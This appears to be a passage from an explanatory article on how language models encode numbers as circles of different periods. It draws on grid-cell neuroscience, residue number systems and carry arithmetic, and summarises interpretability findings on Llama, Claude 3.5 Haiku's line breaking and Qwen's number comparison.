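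When moduli share factors, their remainders can be used to check one another. Guo and Xia also study the moduli 6, 9 and 15, which have a range of 90. If one remainder is known to be exact, the other two may each be off by 1 without any loss of range. All three moduli are multiples of 3, so the exact remainder gives the number's remainder modulo 3, which is enough to correct an error of 1 in the others. If all three remainders may be off by 1, the range drops to 18. Llama's nested periods also share many factors; for example, all except 5 are even. This overlap lets one circle help correct errors in another, but the effect of silencing the parity neurons shows that the longer circles don't fully replace the circle of period 2.

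### What grid cells suggest

The same trade-off between range and protection applies to the brain's grid cells. They come in groups with different spacings, and each group gives the animal's position only up to its own period. In *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location*, Fiete, Burak and Brookings (2008) showed that the groups together could represent positions over distances far greater than their individual periods of roughly 1 to 10 metres. A rat needs much less range to forage, and Fiete and colleagues suggest that the brain could use the excess capacity for error correction.

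Error correction matters most when an animal repeatedly updates its estimated position, because each update can add more noise. In the supporting information to their 2011 paper on grid cells, Sreenivasan and Fiete argue that strong error correction greatly improves such estimates. They showed in the paper itself that a simple neural network can correct errors in the grid code. Errors build up similarly when a model adds a long list of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark leave for future work whether language models contain an error-correcting code of this kind.

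Other researchers propose that grid cells form a nested code. In the code described in *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells* (Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian, 2015), the range equals the largest period, as it does in Llama, and the shorter periods add resolution. To represent positions with as few neurons as possible, each period should be about 1.65 times the next shorter one, or between 1.4 and 1.7 times for realistic neurons. Mathis, Herz and Stemmler (2012) showed that the resolution of nested codes can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even when individual neurons are noisy.

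Llama's periods increase by factors of 2 or 2.5, somewhat more than in this theory. The comparison is only approximate, because the theory concerns positions in two dimensions and minimises the number of neurons. But it still identifies a weakness in the code with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, where the slips of 10 come from the tenfold increase between the last two periods.

The exact choice of periods matters less in a nested code than in a coprime code, where changing the periods from 3, 5 and 7 to 3, 5 and 6 reduces the range from 105 to 30. *Robust and efficient coding with grid cells* (2018) describes a dispute in neuroscience about whether the grid code's efficiency depends on precisely tuned periods.

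### How long can the longest period be?

Noise limits how much longer each period can be than the one before it. Suppose circles with shorter periods determine a number up to multiples of 10. A circle of period 100 must then separate ten positions, 36° apart. With a radius of 1 and noise of σ = 0.2, noise causes an error 12% of the time. If the period is only 5 times the previous one, the error rate is about 0.3%, and if it is twice the previous one, errors almost disappear.

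In principle, a network could therefore add circles with periods of 200, 500 and 1,000, and the noise would set no fixed upper limit on the period. Each new circle would take up more directions in the residual stream and need neurons to compute it.

There is some evidence of a period longer than 100. When Kantamneni and Tegmark examined how individual GPT-J neurons affect the logits of the numbers from 0 to 198, they often found a period of 200. They suggest it may separate the numbers below 100 from those above. On a circle of period 200, 42 and 142 lie opposite each other, so even a noisy reading could tell them apart. Such a circle would also resolve the ambiguity between 14 and 114 that appeared in Llama. Feucht and colleagues found no such circle in Llama, but they searched only for periods up to 150.

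Long periods are also hard to identify from a limited range of numbers. From 0 to 99, a circle of period 100 makes one turn, so we never see it repeat. A circle of period 1,000 covers about 36° over the same range and looks almost like a straight line. The two would behave in nearly the same way for a network that only handles these numbers. The network could use either to represent roughly how large a number is, but would need shorter circles to identify it exactly.

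The same reasoning applies to the circle of 2,000 points from which Levy and Geva tried to read whole numbers. If the circle had a radius of 1, neighbouring points would be 0.003 apart, and reading a number correctly 99% of the time would require noise below 0.06% of the radius. The fact that their probes succeeded less than 1% of the time therefore doesn't rule out a long circle that stores a number's approximate size.

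## Can two numbers be compared by lining up their angles?

Comparing two numbers can mean finding how close they are or which is larger. To wrap text at 50 characters, a model has to detect that a line of 42 characters is nearly full. Picking the larger of 27 and 15 depends on their order instead. Periodic codes make closeness easy to measure but order hard to determine.

### Closeness as an inner product

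Take the points for two numbers on the same circle, at phases x and y. Their inner product multiplies the two cosines, multiplies the two sines and adds the results:

$$\cos x\cos y+\sin x\sin y=\cos(x-y)$$

This is the angle-sum identity with one phase reversed. If a code has several circles of radius 1, the inner product of the codes for a and b adds up one such cosine for each period, like the score of a candidate answer:

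$$v(a)\cdot v(b)=\sum_T\cos\!\left(360^\circ\times\frac{a-b}{T}\right)$$

Only the difference between a and b appears on the right, so 27 and 15 give the same result as 42 and 30. With the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, a difference of 12 gives 1, −0.81, 0.31 and 0.73, which add up to 1.23. Equal numbers give the maximum, 4.

To look for a particular difference k instead of equality, a network can rotate the code for a by the phase of k on every circle. This turns it into the code for a + k, and the inner product becomes

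$$\sum_T\cos\!\left(360^\circ\times\frac{a+k-b}{T}\right)$$

which peaks at b = a + k. With k = 15, the code for 27 matches the code for 42 best.

An attention head suits this calculation because its scores are already inner products of a query and a key. If the query contains the code for b and the key the code for a, the head's weights only have to apply the fixed rotation by k. The head doesn't need an MLP to multiply the coordinates.

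### The periods decide what counts as close

The table gives the *cosine similarity* of two codes, which is their inner product divided by both their lengths. It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The columns are differences between the two numbers:

| Periods | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.59 | −1 |
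| 100, 50, 33⅓ | 1 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.27 | −0.44 | 0.02 | −0.33 |
| 2, 5, 10, 100 | 1 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.95 | 0.83 | −0.40 | 0.50 |

On the circle of period 100 alone, similarity falls steadily as the difference between the two numbers grows, but the peak is very broad. Adding circles of periods 50 and 33⅓ narrows the peak, but similarity then drops to −0.44, climbs back to about zero and drops again as the difference grows.

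The decimal periods measure closeness poorly, since they make 42 far more similar to 52 than to 43. An attention head that used them to find nearby numbers would mostly find the wrong ones.

### Why a single line gives no peak

Suppose that a model stored each number only as a length along one direction. A head could scale and shift each length before multiplying them, so its score would have the form

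$$(pb+q)(ra+s)$$

For a fixed b, this is a straight line in a, so its highest value is at one end of the range. If the query holds 42 and the keys hold line widths from 15 to 150, the best match is either 15 or 150, never 42 or 50.

The code has to bend, but it doesn't have to be a circle. Suppose the key holds both a and a², and the query holds 2b and −1. The score is then

$$2ab-a^2=b^2-(a-b)^2$$

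which does peak at a = b. For b = 42, the score is 1,764 when a is 42, 1,700 when a is 50 and 1,539 when a is 27. The drawback is size, because a² reaches 22,500 for a width of 150. On a circle, every number has a vector of the same length.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku knows that a line is full

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku lines up two number codes in this way when it breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens without any information about how many characters each contains. It has to count the characters in the current line, work out the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word will fit.

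One of their examples ends with "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, the limit is 50, and the next word is "aluminum". It doesn't fit, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin" and the line can continue.

The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. They then averaged the model's internal vectors for each character count from 1 to 150. These 150 average vectors trace a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation, even though a linear probe could predict the count very well, with an R² of 0.985.

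Removing these six dimensions in an early layer had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. The researchers also edited the count directly in the aluminium example. They replaced the six-dimensional part of the vector for 42 characters with the average for another count, and this changed whether the model broke the line.

An attention head that Gurnee and colleagues call a boundary head compares the character count with the line width. Each line-break token holds the width of the line it ends. The head's query at the current token carries the count, and its key at the line break carries the width. To see how the head relates the two, the researchers trained a probe for every possible count and every possible width, then compared the probes' directions before and after passing them through the head's query and key weights.

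In the residual stream, the probe for a count is most similar to the probe for the same width, but their cosine similarity only reaches about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues found that after the head's weights are applied, the similarity reaches almost 1, and each count lines up best with a width slightly larger than itself. The head therefore attends strongly to the line break when the line is nearly full, and the same weights work for any width. In a randomly chosen head from the same layer, the probes showed almost no pattern.

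The weights here map two curves that lie mostly in different directions into one shared space, and they also slide one curve along the other. Only the sliding corresponds to the rotation by k.

### Several heads measure the gap

The output of a single boundary head isn't enough to determine exactly how much room is left. The output peaks at one gap size and falls off on either side, so two different gaps can give the same output. For example, one head in Haiku gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters.

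The model avoids this problem by using several boundary heads, each with a different offset. At gaps where one head's output hardly changes, another's changes quickly. Their sum traces a curve on which each gap has a distinct position, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variation. Removing these two dimensions again mainly harmed line-break prediction. By replacing the estimate of the remaining characters in the aluminium example, the researchers could control whether the model predicted a break.

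The last step depends on order, because the model must check whether the next word is longer than the remaining space. Near the end of the model, the remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, and both curves are only moderately bent. The model can therefore add the two vectors and still tell them apart. A plane then separates all the combinations in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't. On real text, this plane ranked a place that should have a line break above one that shouldn't 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from the model's guess at the next word rather than from the plane.

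So Haiku uses alignment to find the gap between the count and the width, and a nearly straight code to compare that gap with the length of a word. This is possible because the researchers only had to separate lengths from 1 to 15.

The interventions are strong evidence that the model uses these subspaces, but the evidence for the rotation is more indirect. It comes from the heads' weights and from how strongly each head responds at different distances from the end of the line, which matches what we'd expect from the weights. Gurnee and colleagues didn't replace a head's weights with an exact rotation to see if the model still worked.

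### The circle is an idealisation

Haiku's count curve is not strictly periodic. Character counts don't wrap around from 150 to 1, so the curve need not close into a loop. The steps between successive counts are also uneven. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, and the ranges widen as the counts grow. If the steps around a circle shrank in the same way, a fixed rotation would move a large count by more characters than a small one.

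The curve also ripples, becoming negative and then positive again as the difference between two counts grows, much as it does with the periods 100, 50 and 33⅓. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of dimensions. To make each count similar only to its neighbours, the model would ideally use about 150 dimensions. The best approximation with six keeps only the few strongest waves, and dropping the rest causes the ripples.

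In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues check how well circles describe the curve. The waves of a Fourier code explain at most 10% less of the variation than the same number of PCA directions, which explain as much as that many directions can. They also note that most strongly bent curves have no linear map that slides them along themselves. A Fourier code has one, the rotation, and Haiku's curve behaves as if it has one too. The circle is therefore a good approximation of what the head does with the code, though it doesn't describe well where the curve begins and ends.

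### Do open models do the same?

Outside researchers can't inspect Haiku's weights, so they have to test the result in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), the fuller of two attempted reproductions, covers models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. T-Tech wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted a line break in the right place. The GPT-2 models were right 12% to 20% of the time, compared with 78% for Gemma-2-9B. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Pythia-410m reached 64% with far fewer parameters than the largest GPT-2.

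The models that predicted line breaks well also encoded the character count clearly. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe reached an R² of 0.79, and three dimensions captured 97% of the variation in the average vectors. These vectors turned steadily in the plane of the two strongest directions, and T-Tech estimated their period at 155 steps. The estimates for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B were almost the same.

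This period is less informative than it looks, because the positions only ran from 0 to 149 and the curve makes just one turn. The width was also the same in every document, so a model could learn to break lines after about 150 characters without comparing the count with anything. T-Tech reproduces the curve, but describes the probe results as correlational and reports no test of whether attention heads align counts with widths.

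HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) is unfinished and breaks off before stating its main result.

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar behaviour in other tasks. They studied Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B on four kinds of ordered quantity: the depth of nested brackets, the indentation of Python code, positions in a table, and the number of digits in a number. For each attention head, they calculated a "twist score", which measures how much the head's query weights change the relative distances between the values.

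For indentation, the highest twist score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B but only 0.21 and 0.33 in the two Gemma models, and the strongly twisting heads in Qwen kept the levels roughly in order. For the size of numbers, Qwen's heads also had high scores, up to 0.72, but they scrambled the order. Bassi and Tomar conclude that strong twisting alone doesn't mean a head is doing something useful with the order.

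But their twist score doesn't directly test alignment. A pure rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so a head that only rotated a curve would score 0. The score is also computed from the query alone, whereas Haiku's boundary heads line up a query with a key. Low scores in the Gemma models are therefore compatible with the mechanism in Haiku, and high scores in Qwen don't confirm it. Bassi and Tomar's patching experiments measure how well a probe can read the quantity afterwards, so they don't show whether the model's output depends on it.

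### No ordering of a circle survives addition

Aligning two numbers' angles can show that they are 12 apart. To determine which is larger, a model also needs the direction of the difference, which a circle does not define consistently.

An ordering is compatible with addition if adding the same amount to two numbers never changes which comes first. The usual order of the integers has this property. For example, 15 is less than 27, and after adding 10 to both, 25 is still less than 37. No ordering of the points on a circle has it. Suppose one did, and 0° came before 180°. Adding half a turn to both moves the first point to 180° and the second to 360°, which is 0° again, so 180° would have to come before 0°, a contradiction. Assuming that 180° comes before 0° leads to the same problem.

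The last digit of a number is a familiar example of the problem. If 0 comes before 5, then adding 5 to both puts 5 before 10. But the last digit of 10 is 0, so 5 would also come before 0.

We can still choose a starting point, cut the circle there and list the numbers in order around it. We do this when we call 0 the smallest two-digit ending and 99 the largest. But the order depends on where we cut, and addition can move a number past the cut.

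### The half-period rule

If two numbers are close enough, the direction of the shorter way round the circle does give their order. The sine of the difference between their phases shows this direction:

$$\sin(y-x)=\sin y\cos x-\cos y\sin x$$

For codes with period T, the sine of the angle from a to b is sin(360° × (b−a)/T). It is positive when b is ahead of a by less than half a period and negative when b is behind by less than half a period. An attention head can compute it the same way as the cosine, by rotating one of the codes a further quarter turn.

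On the circle of period 100, 27 is 43.2° ahead of 15. The sine of that angle is 0.68, and its positive sign correctly shows that 27 is larger. But 70 is 216° ahead of 10, and the sine is −0.59, as if 70 were smaller. The sign is wrong because the shorter way from 10 to 70 runs backwards through 0. On the circle of period 200, 70 is only 108° ahead of 10, so the sine is 0.95 and its sign is correct.

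| a and b | b − a | Sine, period 100 | Sine, period 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 27 | 12 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| 27 and 42 | 15 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| 10 and 70 | 60 | −0.59 | 0.95 |
| 70 and 30 | −40 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

The last two rows show why shorter circles can't help. The differences 70 − 10 = 60 and 30 − 70 = −40 are 100 apart, so they look identical on every circle whose period divides 100, including all six in Llama-3.1-8B. The first number is larger in one pair and smaller in the other, so no method that uses only the phase differences on those circles can get both pairs right.

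The codes contain enough information to compare two numbers, but a model would have to use each number's position relative to 0, not just the angle between them.

Ordering all the numbers from 0 to 99 by the sign of the sine alone requires a period longer than 198, and ordering those from 0 to 999 requires one longer than 1,998. A period just above the minimum leaves little room for error. With a period of 200, the sine is only 0.03 whether the numbers differ by 1 or by 99, so comparing 0 with 99 is as difficult as comparing 42 with 43.

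A longer circle fixes the comparison of 0 with 99 but brings neighbours even closer together, until it works like a line.

### Comparing lists of remainders

Computer engineers face the same difficulty with residue number systems. With the moduli 3, 5 and 7, the number 27 is (0, 2, 6) and 42 is (0, 2, 0). 42 is larger, but none of its residues is larger than the corresponding residue of 27. Adding 1 repeatedly reaches all 105 lists of residues and then returns to the start, so they can't have an order that is compatible with addition either.

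Subtracting one number from the other doesn't show which is larger. The residues of 42 − 27 represent 15, and those of 27 − 42 represent 90, which is 105 − 15. Both are valid numbers in the range, so the residues don't show that 90 came from a negative result.

Didier, Glandus and colleagues (2025), in *Residue Number System Comparison revisited, a software perspective*, explain that engineers usually convert both numbers to a system in which digits have a fixed rank. In a *mixed-radix* system with these moduli, a number takes the form

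$$n=d_1+3\,d_2+15\,d_3$$

where the digits are smaller than 3, 5 and 7 respectively. For 27, the first digit is its residue modulo 3, which is 0. Subtracting 0 and dividing by 3 gives 9, whose residue modulo 5 is the second digit, 4. Subtracting 4 and dividing by 5 gives 1, the third digit. A computer can do all of this with residues, because dividing by 3 modulo 7, for example, is the same as multiplying by 5.

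The digits of 27 are (0, 4, 1), and the digits of 42 are (0, 4, 2). The third digit counts most, and since 2 is larger than 1, 42 is the larger number. But each digit depends on the ones before it, so the channels no longer work independently. With n moduli, each conversion takes n(n − 1)/2 multiplications, which is 3 for three moduli and 45 for ten.

Didier and colleagues need only one conversion instead of two if they also store each number's residue for one extra modulus, such as 2. To compare 27 with 42, we subtract their residues for 3, 5 and 7, which gives the residues of 90, and convert the result far enough to see that it is even. But 27 is odd and 42 is even, so the stored parities give an odd difference. The two results disagree because the subtraction went below zero and wrapped round, which added 105 and changed the parity. So 27 is smaller. For 42 − 27, both methods give an odd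 difference, so 42 is at least as large as 27.

This is the half-period rule in another form. Adding the modulus 2 doubles the range from 105 to 210, but the numbers still run only from 0 to 104. Differences from 0 to 104 lie in the first half of the longer cycle, and negative differences wrap around into the second half. The parity check shows which half the difference is in, but the computer still has to reconstruct part of the number to use the check.

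Nested periods make comparison easier, because the circle with the longest period gives a number's rough size. A network still needs a reference for where that circle starts.

### Order is simple on a line

On a line, the difference b − a is a linear function of the two codes, and its sign gives the order however far apart the numbers are. This makes a line the natural code for a model that mainly has to order things.

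Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained small one-layer transformers on a hidden ordering of 10 to 20 items, using only comparisons between neighbouring items, such as the fourth and fifth. The models also learned to compare more distant items, and as they did, their embeddings came to lie nearly on a line. With 15 items, the correlation between an item's position on this line and its true rank was 0.96.

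Singh also gives a mathematical reason to expect a line. Suppose the model scores each item by its position along one fixed direction, and each item must score at least γ higher than the one before it. Training with weight decay favours short vectors. Any part of a vector perpendicular to the scoring direction adds length without affecting the comparison, so the solution with the shortest vectors has no such part. It places the items on a single line, centred on zero, with steps of exactly γ.

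The argument assumes that the model reads the order from one direction. A line is the most efficient code for that method, but a model that uses another method might not need one. In Singh's experiments, the line formed but then degraded with further training, and accuracy on distant pairs also fell.

The models became more confident as the distance between two items increased, which fits a line better than a circle. On a line, the difference in position keeps growing with distance, whereas the sine of the angle between two items on a circle would grow for a quarter turn and then shrink. Humans and animals also find distant items easier to compare, which psychologists have long taken as a sign of a mental number line.

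In Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model from Alibaba, Singh found that the months of the year fitted a line less well than the digits or a list of size words such as "tiny" and "gigantic". That makes sense because the months form a cycle, but Singh tested only three short lists and didn't intervene on the model.

### How Qwen picks the larger number

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studied how a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compares two numbers. The prompt gave one example, that the maximum of 12 and 4 is 12, and then asked for the maximum of two other numbers. The model answered correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers.

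The model's number vectors form a curve, so it might have compared numbers by aligning their angles. To find out, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model's state that would change the answer when copied from one prompt to another. In one test, they copied part of the state at the first number in "99 and 61" to the same place in "12 and 61". If that part encodes how large the first number is, the model should now choose the first number as the maximum. The model did so, answering 12 instead of 61. The copied state therefore changes which position the model chooses, and the model then takes the number at that position from the second prompt.

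For the first number, the researchers found a suitable direction with distributed alignment search, the method that Feucht and colleagues used for addition. For the second, they used the direction in which the vectors vary most. The table shows how often copying each part gave the intended first digit on 400 test examples:

| Copied part | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
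| One direction at the first number, after layer 13 | 94.0% | – |
| Whole state at the first number, after layer 13 | 7.2% | – |
| One direction at the second number, after layer 13 | 0% | 79.0% |
| Whole state at the second number, after layer 13 | 0% | 98.0% |
| Both directions at the second number, in layer 14 | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| Whole state at the second number, after layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |

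In Qwen, a change made at the second number's position after layer 14 can alter the value the model uses for the first number, but the same change after layer 13 cannot. A single attention head in layer 14 accounts for most of this difference by copying the first number's size to the second number's position. The head attends to the first number whatever its value, unlike Haiku's boundary heads, whose attention depends on how two numbers compare. Attention in Qwen only brings information about the two numbers to the same position, and the comparison happens later.

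Once both sizes are at the same position, they occupy two nearly perpendicular directions. Copying only the plane these directions span works almost as well as copying the whole 3,584-dimensional state. Moving the state around this plane changed the model's answer as expected, and the boundary between "first" and "second" ran close to the line where the two numbers are equal.

### Twelve neurons that compare

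The MLPs in layers 14 and 15 turn the two sizes into an answer. Hindupur and colleagues estimated how much each of the 37,888 neurons in these layers contributed when the first number changed, and again when the second did. Twelve neurons, six in each layer, were among the top 20 both times.

Of the six neurons in layer 14, some compare the two numbers, but only within a certain range. Others respond when the numbers fall in a particular range or are close together. Neurons in layer 15 combine these partial results, and some of them respond positively whenever the second number is larger and negatively whenever it is smaller. Together they write the answer along a single direction.

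The researchers tested the twelve neurons by copying the plane of sizes from another prompt while holding these neurons at their original values. The copied sizes then had much less effect on the answer. As a control, the researchers held twelve random neurons instead. They also copied the answer direction after layer 15. They had fitted this direction on examples in which the first number changed, and copying it worked in every test of that kind, but in only about 65% of tests in which the second number changed.

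The same approach extends to three numbers. At each number, the model records whether that number is the largest so far. For 15, 42 and 27, it would record yes, yes and no. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the model then picks out the last yes, here 42, but they haven't worked out how it does this. Copying directions in the three-number tests shifted the logits but often didn't change the answer, so the evidence is weaker than for two numbers.

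### How linear is the comparison?

"Linear" here means only that the size of a number lies along one direction, not that the numbers are evenly spaced. Hindupur and colleagues fit the positions with a logarithm, which puts 15 and 27 further apart than 70 and 82. Uneven spacing doesn't affect order as long as a larger number always lies further along.

The evidence is better for the second number than for the first. Copying one learned direction at the first number worked 94% of the time, but copying the whole state there worked only 7% of the time. If the model normally uses that direction, it is odd that copying the whole state, which includes it, has so little effect. Other information in the state may counteract the change, or the search may have found a direction that affects the answer in a way the model doesn't normally use. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that their search method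 can find such shortcuts. The direction for the second number doesn't have this problem, because they took it from the variation in the vectors rather than training it to change the answer.

The choice of numbers also limits the conclusion. All the pairs in the copying tests were at least 10 apart and had different first digits. A rough sense of size is enough for these comparisons, and a line provides that. The model also orders 42 and 43 correctly, but the experiments don't show how. It could use the same line, if the line is precise enough, or it could compare the last digits when the first digits match.

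Hindupur and colleagues claim only that these directions are enough to change the answer. The model may have other ways to compare numbers that it would use if the directions were missing.

### When is alignment enough?

Alignment works well when a model has to detect a particular difference and the possible differences stay within half a period. Line breaking meets both conditions. The boundary heads detect a width slightly larger than the count. The count rarely goes far past the width, so the heads don't have to distinguish a large positive difference from a negative one.

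Finding the larger of any two numbers requires a quantity that keeps rising over the whole range. Both a straight line and part of a long circle provide one. On the circle of period 200, the numbers from 0 to 99 cover just under half a turn, and their cosines fall steadily from 1 to almost −1. The negative of the cosine therefore rises with the number, and a model could use this one coordinate to compare sizes without rotating anything. On the circle of period 100, the cosine starts to rise again after 50, so its negative can't be used to compare numbers over the whole range.

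So a linear direction in Qwen is compatible with a circle, because a sufficiently long circle contains such a direction. The linear direction only shows that the model can compare two numbers without using the rest of the curve. But this direction is too coarse for exact work. On the circle of period 200, the cosines of 42 and 43 differ by only 0.03, so a model also needs the shorter periods or the separate digits to order neighbouring numbers reliably.

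## What happens to the carry?

A rotation takes a point to the right last digit, but the final position doesn't show how many full turns the point made. On the circle of period 10, the phases of 7 and 5 add up to 252° + 180° = 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°. The phases of 1 and 1 add up to 36° + 36° = 72°. Both sums end at the position of the digit 2, but 7 + 5 also carries 1 to the tens digit, and that 1 corresponds to the full turn.

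### The carry is a count of turns

Take two last digits x and y, and let s be the last digit of their sum. Together they make (x + y)/10 turns. Removing the whole turns leaves s/10 of a turn, so the number of whole turns, which is the carry, is

$$c=\frac{(x+y)-s}{10},\qquad s=(x+y)\bmod 10$$

For 7 and 5 this gives (12 − 2)/10 = 1, and for 1 and 1 it gives (2 − 2)/10 = 0. Two digits add up to at most 18, so the carry is never more than 1. In *Digital Finite Group Theory*, García Morales (2026) writes the carry as (x + y)/10 rounded down, which equals 1 exactly when x + y is 10 or more.

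We can also find the carry by comparing the resulting digit s with the starting digit x. Without a carry, s is x + y, which is at least as large as x. With a carry, s is x + y − 10, which is smaller than x because y is at most 9. The carry is therefore 1 exactly when s is smaller than x. For example, 7 + 5 carries because it ends in 2, which is smaller than 7, but 1 + 1 also ends in 2 and doesn't carry, because 2 is not smaller than 1. If a carry also arrives from the place to the right, the outgoing carry is 1 exactly when s is no larger than x. For example, 7 + 9 + 1 = 17, which carries and ends in 7 again.

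So a carry is a comparison, and comparisons are hard on a circle because the order of its points depends on where we cut it. Here the cut has to lie between 9 and 0.

*Carries, group theory, and additive combinatorics* (Diaconis, Shao and Soundararajan, 2013) notes that 45 of the 100 pairs of digits carry. The last digit of the sum partly indicates which ones. Of the ten pairs whose sum ends in 2, three don't carry (0 + 2, 1 + 1 and 2 + 0) and seven do. No pair carries if the sum ends in 9, and nine out of ten carry if it ends in 0. Guessing the more common case for every ending is right for 75 of the 100 pairs. A layer that received only the rotated point would be wrong about whether to carry for at least a quarter of the pairs. To do better, it would also need information about x or y.

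### A rule that links two digits

Suppose we store the numbers from 0 to 99 as pairs of digits, with 27 as (2, 7) and 15 as (1, 5). If we add each place separately modulo 10, we get (3, 2), or 32. The correct rule adds the carry to the tens:

$$(a,x)+(b,y)=\bigl(a+b+c(x,y),\ x+y\bigr)$$

with both places taken modulo 10. A carry that is always 0 also gives a consistent kind of addition, as *Addition Done Right* notes. But the result is two independent copies of the integers modulo 10, not the integers modulo 100.

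Most rules for c would not work at all, because adding three numbers has to give the same total however we group them. Take the last digits 7, 5 and 4. If we start with 7 + 5, we carry 1 and keep 2, and adding 4 gives 6 without another carry. If we start with 5 + 4, we get 9 without a carry, and then 7 + 9 carries 1 and leaves 6. The carry happens at a different step, but both routes send a total of 1 to the tens. In general, the rule has to satisfy

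$$c(x,y)+c(x+y,z)=c(y,z)+c(x,y+z)$$

where the sums inside the brackets are modulo 10. Mathematicians call a rule with this property a *cocycle*. It is the rule that links two digits, by fixing how much the lower digits contribute to the higher one. nLab's *carrying*, an entry in an online reference work for mathematics, shows that the schoolbook rule joins two copies of the integers modulo 10 into the integers modulo 100. Another carry of the same kind then extends these to the integers modulo 1,000, and so on.

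Daniel Isaksen described the carry in two-digit addition as a cocycle in 2002. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (Dawes, Segert and colleagues, 2025) builds on his construction and uses a clock as an example, where the cocycle is the rule that the hour goes up by one when the minutes reach 60.

### Can different digits remove the carry?

The digits don't have to stand for the numbers 0 to 9. Swenberg, in *Talk Notes*, suggests letting the digit 9 stand for 19. Then 9 + 1 is 20, which carries 2, and 5 + 4 is 9, or 19 − 10, which carries −1. If the new meaning of each digit x is α(x) tens higher than the old one, the new carry is

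$$c(x,y)+\alpha(x)+\alpha(y)-\alpha(x+y)$$

The part added to the old rule is called a *coboundary*, and it comes only from the change of labels. The question is whether some α makes the whole expression zero for every pair.

Some choices of digits reduce the number of carries. With digits from −4 to 5, we write 27 as three tens minus 3 and 15 as one ten plus 5. The sum is four tens plus 2, and nothing carries. But 4 + 4 now carries, since 8 is one ten minus 2. These "balanced" digits carry for 25 of the 100 digit pairs, compared with 45 for the digits 0 to 9. Diaconis and colleagues prove that no set of ten digits that includes 0 produces fewer carries for ordinary integers. Alon (2012), in *Minimizing the number of carries in addition*, proves that balanced digits are also the best choice for two-digit numbers that wrap around, if the base is an odd prime. His limit holds even if the two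 summands and the sum each use a different set of digits, as they could in a network that encodes the two inputs and the answer differently.

No choice of digits removes the carry from the integers modulo 100. Suppose we chose ten digits, one for each possible ending, and adding them never produced a carry. Then the sum of any two would also be one of the ten, modulo 100. Doubling the digit that ends in 0 gives a number that also ends in 0, so it would have to give the same digit back, which means that digit is 0. Now add ten copies of the digit ending in 1, which could be 1, 11, 21 and so on. The total ends in 0, so it would have to be 0. But the total is always 10 modulo 100, whichever digit we chose. Ten times 21, for example, is 210, which leaves 10. So at least one of the additions must carry.

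Two separate circles of period 10 have the same problem. If both move one step each time we add 1, together they can distinguish only 10 numbers, however we label their points.

There isn't a nearly carry-free system either. Diaconis and colleagues prove for a wide class of number systems that if carries can't be avoided completely, at least 2/9 of the pairs of digits must carry. For the integers modulo 100, this is at least 23 of the 100 pairs. Relabelling can therefore, at best, roughly halve the number of carries.

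### Splitting a number without a carry

Addition modulo 10 can be split into two smaller additions with no carry between them. Every last digit is the sum, modulo 10, of one number from {0, 5} and one from {0, 2, 4, 6, 8}, and adding two numbers from the same set gives another number in that set. For example, 7 is 5 + 2 and 5 is 5 + 0. Adding the parts modulo 10 gives 5 + 5 = 0 and 2 + 0 = 2, so 7 + 5 ends in 2. The first part determines the digit's remainder modulo 2, and the second determines its remainder modulo 5.

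The integers modulo 100 split in the same way into remainders modulo 4 and modulo 25, so each one is the sum of a multiple of 25 and a multiple of 4. For example, 27 is 75 + 52 modulo 100, and 15 is 75 + 40. When we add 27 and 15, the multiples of 25 add up to 150, which is 50 modulo 100, and the multiples of 4 add up to 92. Together they make 142, which is 42 modulo 100.

| Integers | Parts | Does one part need a carry from the other? |
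|---|---|---|
| mod 10 | mod 2 and mod 5 | No |
| mod 100 | mod 4 and mod 25 | No |
| mod 100 | tens and units, both mod 10 | Yes |
| mod 4 | two binary digits, both mod 2 | Yes |
| mod 25 | two base-5 digits, both mod 5 | Yes |

By the Chinese remainder theorem, two parts of a number can be added independently if their moduli have no common factor. A network can therefore compute a last digit on separate circles of period 2 and 5. It can't extend this to two digits by adding more circles of period 2 and 5, because the tens and units share the modulus 10 and the tens digit depends on the carry from the units.

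Splitting a number into its remainders modulo 4 and 25 avoids carrying during the addition, but it doesn't produce decimal digits. The remainders of 42 are 2 and 17, and finding the tens digit, 4, requires reconstructing the number from them. A model with a single token for 42 can skip this step and select that token, but a model that writes one digit at a time has to separate the tens from the units.

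### The circle of period 100 includes the carry

On the circle of period 100, adding 27 and 15 needs no separate step for the carry when the units pass 10. The phase of 27 is 97.2°, of which 72° comes from the two tens and 25.2° from the seven units. The phase of 15 is 54°, of which 36° comes from the ten and 18° from the five units. The units together contribute 43.2°, more than the 36° between one ten and the next, so they move the point past 40. The total is 151.2°, the position of 42.

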